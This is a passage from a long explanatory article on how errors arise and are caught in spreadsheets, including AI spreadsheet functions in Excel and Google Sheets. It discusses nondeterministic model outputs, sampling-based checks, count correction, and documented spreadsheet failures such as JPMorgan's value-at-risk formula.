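Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under the original text, most of the high-risk rules would start to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

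Making people aware of a bias, much like Panko's warning, may help, but the warned students still got most of their forecasts wrong. The Act also doesn't say what share of errors an overseer should catch. If an AI-made workbook has ten errors and the spreadsheet detection rates apply, a person who reads every formula will find about six. A person who reads half will find about three, and one who only glances at the total may find none. All three could sign a form saying that a human had reviewed the work.

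The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The spreadsheet experiments with groups of reviewers support a rule like this.

An incomplete check still helps. In the earlier example of a result that depended on 100 cells, a single review lowered the chance of a wrong answer from 87% to 55%. Even Panko, who compares a quick look at the results to treating a cold with whiskey, thinks people should do it because it is simple and takes little effort, but the danger is that they do no further checking.

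A significant minority of the managers Caulkins and colleagues interviewed thought that someone would notice any error large enough to matter before it affected a decision. They saw the spreadsheet as one source of information among several, and relied on their own knowledge of the business to catch a figure that made no sense.

This is a reasonable defence against some errors, but it has limits. One analyst in the same study found a modelling error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of the board presentation. A formula pointed to a blank cell and left out a large part of the analysis, yet the result had passed many sniff tests. Some organisations also used spreadsheets to generate bills automatically, so no manager reviewed each figure before it took effect.

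## Cells whose answers can change, and how to check them

Suppose a chain of shops has 5,000 customer comments in column A of a spreadsheet and wants to know how many are complaints. One option is an ordinary formula that looks for a word:

`=IF(ISNUMBER(SEARCH("refund",A2)),"Complaint","Other")`

Another is Google's AI function:

`=AI("Is this a complaint? Answer Complaint or Other.",A2)`

The first formula is much easier to audit than a language model, but it is bad at identifying complaints. It labels "The refund came quickly, thank you" as a complaint and misses "My kettle arrived broken". A current language model would almost certainly get both right, along with most of the other comments.

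### Why one check can cover 5,000 rows

An auditor can predict both mistakes by reading the first formula, without reading any comments. Because the other rows use copies of that formula, this one inspection covers all 5,000 rows, provided nobody has overwritten a copy. The formula is also deterministic, so the audit remains valid when the sheet is recalculated.

Copies of the AI function share only the instruction. The model applies it to each comment separately, and an auditor can't tell from the instruction how the model will interpret sarcasm. The column therefore holds 5,000 separate answers, and running the function again on the same comment may produce a different one.

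Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem with numbers. In *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function*, Bastick (2025) asked Excel's AI function to project the sales of five products over five years from their starting sales and growth rates. One cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, and every figure for the final year was wrong. Ordinary formulas would have shown which numbers the sheet multiplied, but this one showed only the prompt. The function ran on a small model from April 2025, and newer models are better at arithmetic, but a reviewer would still have to redo the calculation to check the result.

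Sometimes an AI model can write a rule instead of supplying the answers. Chris Menard Training's *Excel COPILOT Function Is Going Away* describes a test in which Excel's Copilot pane had to extract the ZIP codes from 26 untidy addresses. It wrote this formula and filled it down the column:

`=REGEXEXTRACT(C2,"\d{5}",0,0)`

The formula takes the first run of five digits. None of the 26 addresses had a five-digit house number, but a reviewer can see that the formula would go wrong if one did. In another test, the pane had to rate 40 comments about a cafeteria as positive or negative. No short formula can do that, and the pane entered the ratings as fixed values. It makes sense to ask for a formula whenever a rule can do the job, and to use the model's own answers only when no rule can.

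### Answers that change and answers that go stale

Excel's COPILOT function entered preview in August 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches*. Its help page warned that the function might return different results when recalculated. Microsoft advised against using it for numerical calculations or for work with legal, regulatory or compliance implications, such as financial reporting.

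The function could read a whole range at once and fill a column from a single reply. In the cafeteria test, one formula rated all 40 comments. Chris Menard Training found that editing one comment made Excel recalculate every rating, so someone who fixed a typo in row 2 could change the rating in row 30 without noticing. The function also rated one comment "Mixed", although the prompt asked for positive or negative. A formula that counted the positive and negative ratings would have left that comment out.

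Usage limits made it hard to avoid long ranges. According to Bastick, the function allowed 300 calls an hour, so 5,000 separate calls would have taken almost 17 hours. But Microsoft acknowledged that the function could omit rows when it returned a long list. If the reply skipped one comment, every later label would move up a row, next to the wrong comment.

Microsoft withdrew Excel's COPILOT function on 14 September 2026, before it reached the general public. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* reports that the full launch had been set for January 2027. Microsoft's notice, *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), gave the reason that the change "helps streamline the Copilot experience within Excel" and directed users to the side pane, which offers many of the same features. Office Watch pointed out in August that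 Microsoft had given no technical reason and had not said whether existing formulas would keep returning results.

Google's function is still available on several paid plans, and it works differently. It generates an answer only when the user clicks a button. If someone later edits the prompt or a cell that the formula explicitly refers to, Sheets keeps the old answer and marks the cell as out of sync, as Google (2025) explained at the launch. The user decides when to refresh it. The version history attributes the edit to the person who clicked, which at least records who accepted the answer.

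Google has been expanding the function. In April 2026, it introduced Fill with Gemini, which fills a column from a few examples or a written request (Google, 2026). Google's *Fill with Gemini in Sheets now available in 11 additional languages* (2026) describes the feature as an entry point to the existing AI function. *Gemini in Google Sheets is getting faster, smarter, and easier to trust* (Sood, 2026) reports that by late October it could fill 3,000 cells per request. At that limit, 5,000 comments would take two requests. Users can also see the web sources behind an individual cell, which helps them check a hotel price but not whether a comment is a complaint.

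The out-of-sync mark misses some outdated answers. Google warns that if a user builds the prompt by joining text and cell references with the & sign, Sheets doesn't offer to refresh the answer when one of those cells changes. The user has to work out when to refresh it. The mark probably also misses changes to information on the web. The function has drawn on Google Search since October 2025, and Google (2025) suggests using it for weather and cinema listings. A new forecast or listing doesn't alter the prompt or any cell, so the answer could go out of date with no mark.

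| | What happens when a comment changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Excel's COPILOT function (withdrawn) | Excel asks the model again | Labels that someone has checked may change unnoticed |
| Google's AI function | Sheets keeps the old label and marks it | The label stays out of date until someone refreshes it |
| Labels pasted as values | Nothing | The label goes out of date with no mark |

Google's design is safer for results that someone has already checked. An old label may be out of date, but it is the one the person approved, and the mark usually shows where to look again. That advantage disappears if the user refreshes the whole column to clear a few marks, because this replaces all the checked answers with new ones. Refreshing only the marked cells leaves the other checked answers in place.

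Excel users could get a similar result by hand. Microsoft's help page suggested copying the answers and pasting them back as values to keep them from recalculating. The labels then become hard-coded values that stay the same, but a reader can no longer see the prompt that produced them unless someone has written it down.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it scores every entry in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the software may then draw the next token at random according to those probabilities. If a comment gets 70% for "Complaint" and 30% for "Other", the shop would see "Other" about three times in ten.

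A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 distinct versions of the reply. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

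The differences come from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three significant digits, it would add 4 to 1,000, round 1,004 to 1,000, and get 1,000 again after adding another 4. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so they have the same problem on a smaller scale.

The order depends on how busy the server is. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the sums. The label on a shop's comment can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at the same moment. The effect is tiny and matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But each token influences the ones after it, so once two replies differ in one place, they can differ more and more from there.

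When a model answers with a one-word label, rounding would probably change the label only for borderline comments. Rounding is more likely to change the answer when a model writes out its reasoning first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper, found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics chips, could change a model's responses. In reasoning models, small rounding differences early on could lead to a different line of reasoning and affect how often the model was right.

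Engineers know how to fix the rounding problem. After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slowed the model down, with the improved version taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for organisations that run models on their own machines. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

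Spreadsheet users can't apply any of these fixes themselves. The functions from Microsoft and Google accept a prompt and some cells, with no setting for temperature. Hydari and Iqbal note that even where a service lets users set the seed (the starting point of the random draw), doing so usually can't remove variation from the provider's servers.

### A new model behind the same formula

Even if a provider removed all the randomness, the labels could still change when it replaced the model. Microsoft warned that the model behind COPILOT would evolve and that results might change "even with the same arguments".

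A better model can also replace some correct labels with wrong ones. Say the old model got 250 of the 5,000 labels wrong (5%) and the new one gets 150 wrong (3%). If the two models' errors are unrelated, about 142 of those 150 are on comments that the old model labelled correctly. The column has fewer errors overall, but a person who checked and approved the old labels now has about 142 errors that weren't there before. The real number would probably be lower, because comments that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the next.

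Anyone who needs the approved results later should save the labels as values, along with the prompt, the date and the model's name if the provider discloses it. Before switching to a new model, they can run it on comments that a person has already labelled and check which answers change.

### Random numbers, live prices and repeatable mistakes

Spreadsheets were never fully repeatable. For decades, Excel has had functions that draw random numbers or read the clock, and many workbooks import share prices that change by the minute.

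Random functions are easier to check than AI functions because the formula specifies exactly how the result can vary. A reviewer who reads `=RANDBETWEEN(1,6)` knows that the cell will keep changing, but that the result will always be a whole number from one to six, each equally likely. One inspection therefore covers every copy of the formula. When an AI function labels comments, a reviewer can't tell from the formula how often a label will change, or for which comments.

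The objection is stronger for live data. A workbook that imports share prices can't reproduce last month's valuation unless someone saved last month's prices. As with AI labels, the remedy is to save the values that went into the result. But a price changes because the market moved, and anyone can compare it with the exchange's figure. An AI label can change even when the comment hasn't, and to check it, a person has to read the comment and decide whether the label is right.

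Repeatability also doesn't make an answer right. The shop owner's payroll tax formula from the first section gave the same wrong number every time. Repeatable output only means that a check stays valid after someone has done it. An AI function that never varied would still need 5,000 checks the first time.

Variation can even help reveal errors, since two different answers can't both be completely right. Office Watch's *Excel's COPILOT() Function Gets Facts Wrong* describes a sheet with two COPILOT lists of Australian airports. Gold Coast Airport belonged on both lists but appeared in only one, although the prompts differed only in small ways that shouldn't have affected the answer. Anyone who compared the lists would have spotted the omission. The shop could likewise label its comments twice and read the ones where the labels disagree. This would find many of the borderline cases, but not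 mistakes the model makes both times.

### Checking 300 comments

Few people will read all 5,000 comments, since they used AI to avoid doing that. Checking a random sample can give an upper limit for how many labels are wrong.

The first step is to save the labels as values, so that the sample and the final count are based on the same answers. The owner can then copy the sheet, put `=RAND()` beside each comment in the copy, save those numbers as values too, sort the rows by them and take the first 300. The top 300 rows of the original sheet may all come from the same month or shop, so checking those is not a substitute for checking a random sample.

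Suppose a person checks the 300 and finds no errors. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, each randomly chosen label would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 were right would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If more than 1% were wrong, a clean sample would be even less likely. The owner can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows for almost 50 wrong labels out of 5,000.

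When a sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so a clean sample of 100 gives a limit of about 3%. The size of the full list hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks would give the owner about the same limit for 50,000 comments.

If the sample does contain errors, the owner can estimate a range for the true error rate. Six errors in 300 would suggest a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%, or roughly 50 to 200 comments. The owner then has to decide whether that is accurate enough for the purpose. It may be fine for choosing which shop to visit first but unacceptable for deciding who gets a refund.

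This calculation assumes that the checker never misses a wrong label. Reviewers of ordinary spreadsheets find only about 60% of errors, and if that rate applied here, a clean sample of 300 would put the limit at about 1.7%. People may do better with short comments than with formulas, but it is easy to agree with a label that is already on the screen. It is safer to hide the AI's labels, have the checker label the 300 comments independently, and then compare the two columns. The checker also needs a written definition of a complaint. One of the cafeteria comments praised the salad bar and asked for more protein, and two careful people could disagree about whether that is a complaint.

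### Correcting the count

The shop wants to know how many complaints there are, and a low error rate doesn't guarantee an accurate count. Suppose the AI labels 600 of the 5,000 comments (12%) as complaints. The owner has also found that it flags 90% of real complaints (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the other comments unflagged (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 5% of them.

If *p* is the true share of complaints, the flagged comments are made up of 90% of the complaints and 5% of everything else:

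0.12 = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%

The shop has about 412 complaints and not 600. The full breakdown shows where the others came from:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 371 | 41 | 412 |
| Other comments | 229 | 4,359 | 4,588 |
| Total | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 |

The model labels almost 95% of the comments correctly, with only 270 errors, but its count of complaints is 46% too high, and 38% of the comments it flags aren't complaints. Other comments outnumber complaints eleven to one, so even a small rate of false alarms adds more to the count than missed complaints take away.

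The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the sensitivity and specificity estimates. The figure would be about 301 complaints if the true specificity were 93%, and about 517 if the true specificity were 97%. A random sample of 300 comments can't measure specificity much more precisely than that four-point range. It would also contain only about 25 complaints, too few for a good estimate of sensitivity.

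If the owner can check some of this month's comments, they would do better to check 150 of the flagged comments and 150 of the rest, work out the share of real complaints in each group, multiply each share by the size of its group, and add the results. With the numbers in the table, about 62% of the flagged group and 0.9% of the unflagged group would be complaints, which gives the same total of 412. The margin of error would be roughly 80 complaints either way, compared with about 150 if the owner checked 300 comments at random and ignored the AI's labels.

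The formula is more useful for later months. The owner can measure sensitivity and specificity once, on a large set of comments, and use those rates to correct each new count without checking more comments. This works as long as the model, the prompt and the kind of comments stay the same. If the model flags fewer than 5% of comments one month, the formula gives a negative number of complaints, a clear sign that the old rates no longer apply.

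Neither method shows which labels are wrong. The shop can report 412 complaints to its managers, but if it replies to the 600 flagged customers, it will apologise to 229 people who didn't complain and miss 41 who did.

### When a sample misleads

Rare, serious errors are the hardest to catch. Suppose three of the 5,000 comments describe an allergic reaction and the AI labels all three as "Other". A random sample of 300 has an 83% chance of containing none of them. The owner would correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, but still not know about the allergic reactions. A better check would be to search all the comments for words such as "allergic" or "hospital" and have a person read every match.

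A low average error rate can also hide a group in which nearly every answer is wrong. If the shop has 30 comments in Welsh and the AI mislabels them all, that is 0.6% of the list. A sample of 300 would typically include one or two, which would look like isolated mistakes. The owner could find the pattern by taking a separate sample from each language, or from any other group the AI might handle differently.

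Errors can also cluster by position. If an AI reply skips row 2,000 and moves all the later labels up by one, the first 300 rows will look perfect, but the labels from row 2,000 on will belong to the wrong comments. A random sample from the whole column would probably reveal this quickly. Checking that the number of labels matches the number of comments would also help.

A sample also covers only the answers the model has already given. After someone refreshes the column or the provider changes the model, the earlier result describes labels that are no longer in the sheet. The owner needs a new sample, although a small one may be enough if a comparison shows that few labels have changed.

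### Databases that guarantee a level of accuracy

Neither Google's nor Microsoft's help page gives an error rate for its function, but some database researchers have built AI operations with statistical guarantees. *Semantic Operators* (2024) presents LOTUS, a system in which users can filter, join or group rows of data by describing what they want in words. For example, a user could filter rows by asking to keep only the complaints.

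Using the best available model on every row is expensive, so LOTUS combines it with a cheaper one. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) describes how the filter works. LOTUS takes a sample of the rows and uses it to set two thresholds for the cheap model's score. It counts rows above the upper threshold as complaints, rules out rows below the lower one, and sends only the rows in between to the expensive model. LOTUS sets the thresholds so that the result meets an accuracy target with a chosen probability.

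The tests in *Semantic Operators* used a default target of 90% accuracy with a failure probability of 20%, so up to one run in five could miss the target. Users can ask for a stricter guarantee, but the system then has to send more rows to the expensive model. Costs can be up to 1,000 times lower than those of the high-quality methods the paper used for comparison.

These guarantees seem fairly reliable. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026), LOTUS and a similar system called BARGAIN each met a 95% accuracy target in all 100 runs on a collection of medical research data. A third system, ScaleDoc, met it in 92. LOTUS reduced the use of the expensive model by 67% and BARGAIN by 37%. But *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* points out that the combination can cost more than using the expensive model alone, because the cheap model still has to read every row.

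LOTUS's guarantee covers agreement with the expensive method, not correctness. If its labels match the expensive model's 90% of the time and the expensive model is right 95% of the time, as many as 15% of the labels could be wrong. Someone still has to check a sample by hand to find out how often the expensive model is right.

The guarantee also covers only one operation at a time, as *When Plans Change Answers* (2026) notes. Suppose the shop filters comments for complaints, then for those about delivery, then for those that request a refund. If each filter makes the right decision on 90% of comments and the errors are independent, all three decisions are right for only about 73% of comments. Errors therefore build up across a chain of AI operations much as they do across spreadsheet formulas that depend on one another.

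## How a spreadsheet error becomes a loss

Most spreadsheet errors probably cause no loss, because someone fixes them or they don't affect any number that matters. Some of the exceptions end up in the news, and the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) has kept a public archive of these "horror stories" for two decades.

### What is in the archive

In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) extended the archive to 2026, removed duplicates and doubtful cases, and classified the remaining 121. (They report setting aside ten of 129 cases, which would leave 119, but the categories in their table add up to 121.) They used ChatGPT to suggest rough initial groups, then reviewed the cases one by one, moved those in the wrong group, and settled on 12 categories, with each case in exactly one.

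| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and logic errors | 35 | A university budget formula projected a rise in enrolment instead of a fall |
| Data entry | 19 | Kodak typed extra zeros and overstated severance costs by $11 million |
| Data handling, such as pasting and sorting | 17 | A row shifted, and a Californian county received $80 million too much |
| Hidden or embedded data | 12 | Northern Ireland's police published the names of all 10,799 staff |
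| Governance | 10 | A regulator fined Credit Suisse £5.6 million for relying too much on complex trading spreadsheets |
| Capacity, format and conversion | 6 | The UK lost 16,000 Covid test results for a week |
| Disclosure of the wrong file | 3 | A school in Hull sent parents its spreadsheet of new pupils |
| Security attack | 1 | Attackers hid malware in an Excel file |
| Fraud, poor design, broken links and unclassified | 18 | A cashier hid rows to cover up a theft |

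The first three categories account for 71 cases, or 59%. These ordinary errors occur in every period from 1995 to 2026.

Another 32 cases, about a quarter, are in the five categories from hidden data to security attacks, where the calculations can all be correct. Some of these cases did involve bad data, such as the missing Covid results and the gene names that Excel turned into dates, but in many every number was right. Publishing the Northern Irish police file would have put officers in danger even if a reviewer had approved every formula in it.

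The most serious case in the archive happened in 2022, when a spreadsheet from the UK Ministry of Defence exposed about 18,700 Afghan applicants for resettlement because their details were in hidden rows. The government secretly resettled those it judged to be in danger, at a reported cost of hundreds of millions of pounds or more. Cell error rates and detection rates don't measure the risk of exposing hidden data.

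### Why it gives no failure rate

The archive can't show how often spreadsheets fail, because nobody knows how many spreadsheets were in use or how many failures went unreported. It omits near misses, errors that companies corrected internally, and disasters that nobody traced to a spreadsheet. Public bodies are probably over-represented, since they often have to explain their mistakes in public.

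Trends are also hard to interpret. The archive has 16 cases from 1995 to 2009 and 42 from 2020 to 2026, but that doesn't mean spreadsheets got worse. Thorne and Collins added 28 cases by searching for reports from mid-2024 onwards, and nobody seems to have searched the earlier years the same way. Hidden-data cases rose from one in the first period to eight in the last, and some of that rise may come from closer attention to privacy breaches.

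The archive is more useful for showing how an error gets past people and what happens next.

### Five errors and what they cost

In November 1994 the investment company Fidelity estimated that its Magellan fund would pay a year-end dividend of $4.32 a share. Magellan was the largest mutual fund in the United States, with about three million shareholders. RISKS Digest (1995) quotes a letter in which the company's president later explained that the estimate was wrong because an accountant left out the minus sign on a $1.3 billion loss when copying it from the fund's financial records into a separate spreadsheet. The spreadsheet treated the loss as a gain, so its total was off by $2.6 billion.

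The first review missed the error. The fund's records were correct throughout, so checking the figure against them would have revealed it. Fidelity found the error later, during the normal checks before payment, which included a review by outside auditors. The Los Angeles Times' *Magellan to Have No Dividend* reported that the company then announced there would be no payment. The $2.6 billion that people often remember was the size of the mistake. The fund didn't lose that money, and the main harm was embarrassment.

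TransAlta, a Canadian power company, lost money after using a faulty spreadsheet in 2003 to bid for contracts linked to congestion on New York's power grid. Pryor (2003), in *TransAlta Corporation*, explains that someone pasted figures into the wrong position, which matched bids with the wrong prices. Comparing each line with the intended bid before submission would have revealed the mistake. TransAlta found out only when the grid operator told it which bids had succeeded. It had bought more contracts than it wanted, at higher prices than it intended, and the rules did not let it withdraw. The company put the cost at $24 million, which Pryor gives as Canadian dollars, and attributed it to a clerical error.

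Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which manages about $1.5 trillion, announced in 2024 that a wrong date had cost it about $92 million. Someone had entered the date in the calculation of the fund's benchmark, the mix of investments it has to measure itself against. A second person could have checked the date against the benchmark's rules. Thorne and Collins don't explain how the fund found the error, but a quick look at the totals probably wouldn't have revealed it, because $92 million is about $6 in every $100,000 that the fund manages. The size of the loss probably depended on how markets moved, since a fund that aims at a slightly wrong benchmark may also gain by luck.

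At the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, someone processing a customer's refund typed an account number into the payment amount field. The company sent A$10.5 million, and the mistake went unnoticed for seven months. Thorne and Collins blame the delay on a failure to compare the payment with the refund due. They don't say how the mistake was eventually discovered. Crypto.com's final loss would depend on how much of the money it recovered.

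### How much of JPMorgan's loss came from a formula?

The JPMorgan case is the most famous of the five and the easiest to exaggerate. In 2012 the bank lost more than $6.2 billion on derivatives, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan cuts Dimon pay*. The press called the trader responsible the London Whale because of the size of his positions. His unit had a new model of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the bank's own investigation, which found that the model "operated through a series of Excel spreadsheets" and that staff had to copy and paste data between them.

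One formula was supposed to measure the percentage change in a rate. It correctly subtracted the old rate from the new one, but then divided by "their sum instead of their average". The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula always gave half the right answer. For a rise from 100 to 110, it would have given 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The investigators concluded that this probably halved the model's measure of volatility and lowered the value at risk.

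Checking one row by hand would have exposed the error. The bank's Model Review Group reviewed and approved the model before anyone used it, but asked for it to be automated and for one other repair. When the group reviewed the model again after the losses, it found that nobody had automated it and that it contained several more errors, including the wrong division.

The spreadsheet underestimated risk, but it was traders who built positions so large that the bank couldn't easily get out of them. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) blamed the unit's poor "judgment, execution and escalation", and said that scrutiny had not kept up with the growing complexity of its trades. The low risk figure may have made it easier for the traders to keep going. The formula's share of the $6.2 billion loss is unknown, and it could be close to zero if the traders would have taken the same positions anyway.

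### Why the decision matters more than the error

Thorne and Collins argue that the harm from a spreadsheet error depends mainly on the decision based on the spreadsheet, and much less on the spreadsheet's size or the type of error. They point to similar errors with very different results. In 2018, a £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, an already fragile UK drinks company. In 2015, a similar error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, ended with officials discovering about $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

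Simple spreadsheets can also do great harm. An error in a design spreadsheet for a children's hospital in Edinburgh gave the wrong ventilation specification. The consequences became clear only eight years later, when the building was already complete. Officials judged it unsafe to open, and the repairs cost £16 million.

The five cases mostly support the argument, though they suggest that it also matters whether people can reverse the decision. Fidelity's mistake was about a hundred times the size of TransAlta's loss, but it was in an estimate, which Fidelity could withdraw, unlike TransAlta's bid. Sutter County, the Californian county in the table, noticed its extra $80 million and gave it back.

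The archive contains hardly any harmless errors in important spreadsheets, because such errors rarely make the news. Thorne and Collins therefore can't measure how much more dangerous an error becomes when an important decision depends on the spreadsheet.

The size of the spreadsheet and the type of error also affect the chance that a result is wrong and nobody notices. Suppose a sheet with ten cells is used to set a tax rate, while a model with 500 cells gives background for a discussion. If each cell has a 2% chance of being wrong, the small sheet gives a wrong result 18% of the time and the large one almost always does. If a wrong tax rate costs $1 million and a wrong background figure costs $1,000, the expected losses are about $180,000 and $1,000, so the small sheet deserves much more checking even though it is much more likely to be right.

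In practice, as Caulkins and colleagues heard in their interviews, an important spreadsheet may get less checking than usual.

### Comparing the result with an independent record

Reconciliation means comparing a result with an independently produced record. A shop does this when it compares the cash in the till with the day's sales. The method assumes there may already be an error, and Thorne and Collins recommend it because it doesn't require the person who built the spreadsheet to be any more careful or skilled.

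They argue that reconciliation would have caught the Crypto.com payment. It would probably have caught three of the other errors as well:

| Case | Independent record | Would a comparison have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The fund's financial records | Yes, the two figures had opposite signs |
| TransAlta | A list of the intended bids | Yes, if someone compared each line |
| Norway's fund | The rules for the benchmark | Probably, if someone checked the date |
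| Crypto.com | The refund the customer was due | Yes, at once |
| JPMorgan | The portfolio's actual daily losses | Only after weeks of use |

Comparing column totals might not have caught TransAlta's error. A company that wants to buy 10 contracts at $5 and 100 at $1 would spend $150. If someone swaps the two prices when pasting them, the prices still add up to $6 and the quantities to 110, but the bids now cost $510. To catch the mistake, the person checking has to compare each line, or at least the total cost.

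JPMorgan had no record of the true volatility to compare with the spreadsheet. Banks can compare a risk estimate with the losses that follow, but this takes time. Suppose a correct value at risk is one that losses exceed on one day in 20. If a faulty formula halves it, losses will exceed it on about one day in five, assuming daily gains and losses follow a bell curve. In a month with 20 trading days, the bank would expect one such day and see about four. That would be a useful warning, but traders would already have had a month to act on the wrong figure. Recalculating a few rows independently would have been a quicker check.

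Reconciliation can also catch errors that people rarely find by reading formulas, such as the insurance missing from the shop's budget. The owner can compare the budget with last year's bank statements, which will show the payment of 600. The same check works on a number that an AI model supplied without a formula, if there is an independent figure to compare it with.

The record has to be independent. If the owner copies last year's budget and it left out the insurance, comparing the two won't reveal the omission. The comparison also has to come before anyone acts on the number. Fidelity's auditors looked at the right records, but only after the company had published its estimate. Fidelity then promised to check future estimates as rigorously as actual payments.

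### Errors from AI that reached clients and officials

No one has publicly traced a large loss to an AI model's work inside a spreadsheet. Since 2025, several reports that consultants prepared with AI have contained serious errors, but it isn't clear that AI produced the incorrect figures in them.

The best-documented recent case is a report on merging three universities in Western Australia, which the state paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$166,000 to write. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) reported in October that the government had demanded changes after people on the internet found errors, and some of the references did not exist. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix. One gave the total of two costs as A$399 million, when they added up to A$659 million.

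Anyone could have found that error by adding the two numbers again. Deloitte said it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, not to calculate costs. AI generated the false references, but the wrong total may have come from a person, a spreadsheet or AI. The government sought a refund. It said it had been told that the errors didn't affect the report's modelling or findings, so the only known loss is the cost of the report and its correction.

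A Deloitte report for Wellington's city council concluded in November 2025 that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026) describes council papers that revealed double counting and an overstatement of NZ$21.5 million. The mayor said that AI had written "large chunks" of the report but not which ones, so it is unclear whether AI made the error. People also commonly double count, and Thorne and Collins include double counting in their definition of formula and logic errors.

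Other cases involved text. KPMG withdrew a report about AI because it contained false case studies (Umesh, 2026, *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*). Made-up references are easier to trace to AI than wrong sums, because people rarely invent a source by accident but often add up the wrong cells.

### What finance workers believe

Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of respondents to a September 2026 survey believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of that group, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The survey suggests that AI errors often reach clients, but it measured what respondents believed. Macabacus, which sells Microsoft 365 software to finance teams, sponsored the survey, and the respondents were its own users.

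So about 29% of all respondents suspected an error that nobody had noticed. About a third may have known of a specific error. The other 38% were confident that no error had escaped, but they could be wrong, given how badly Panko's students judged their own spreadsheets.

The headlines claimed more than the survey showed. Macabacus titled its press release *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), although some of the errors may have reached only a manager. Randall's headline refers to most firms, but the survey counted people, several of whom could work at the same firm and be reporting the same error. Macabacus has 75,000 users, but Randall doesn't say how many of them answered. People who had seen an AI error may also have been more likely to respond.

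In the survey, 85 percent of respondents also said they spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-made models and other content before it went to a client. At the speed code inspectors work, half an hour is enough to check 50 to 100 formulas, which would cover only a small model.

In a separate survey, 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company (Gaetano, 2026, *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*). This is somewhat better evidence than suspicions because it refers to audit findings. But the figure doesn't show how many of the errors were in spreadsheets, or whether they cost anything.

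### Why a loss might not be visible yet

Companies' published accounts show no obvious wave of AI errors. When a company finds a serious mistake in its published accounts, it issues a corrected version called a restatement. *Financial restatements drop 18%* (Hood, 2026) reports that restatements fell by almost a fifth in 2025, continuing a long decline. This is mildly reassuring, but errors from 2025 may take years to be discovered. The Crypto.com payment went undiscovered for seven months, and the Edinburgh error had no visible effect for eight years.

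It may also be hard to tell that AI caused a loss. A wrong number in a cell looks the same whether a person mistyped it or pasted it from a chatbot's reply. Thorne and Collins have no separate category for AI, so such a case would probably go under data entry.

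## Which ways of building spreadsheets lowered error rates

Powell and colleagues found that very few studies offer evidence for the many recommendations on how to avoid spreadsheet errors. Building spreadsheets in groups has the best results, and training in spreadsheet design has mixed results. Naming cells, a popular recommendation, seems to have made novices' work worse.

### Building in groups

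In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) asked 132 business students to build a projected income statement from a written problem. The correct model had 42 cells, half of them formulas. Some students worked alone, and others sat together in pairs or groups of four, with each group building one spreadsheet. In *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* (2001), they compared people working alone with groups of three.

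| Experiment | Builders | Spreadsheets | Cells wrong | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alone | 42 | 5.6% | 79% |
| First | Pairs | 23 | 3.8% | 78% |
| First | Fours | 11 | 1.9% | 64% |
| Second | Alone | 35 | 4.6% | 86% |
| Second | Threes | 15 | 1.0% | 27% |

In the first experiment, only groups of four made significantly fewer errors than individuals. The result was stronger in the second experiment, where groups of three made 78% fewer errors than people working alone. Three people are unlikely to work better than four, and with so few groups, the difference between the two experiments could easily be chance.

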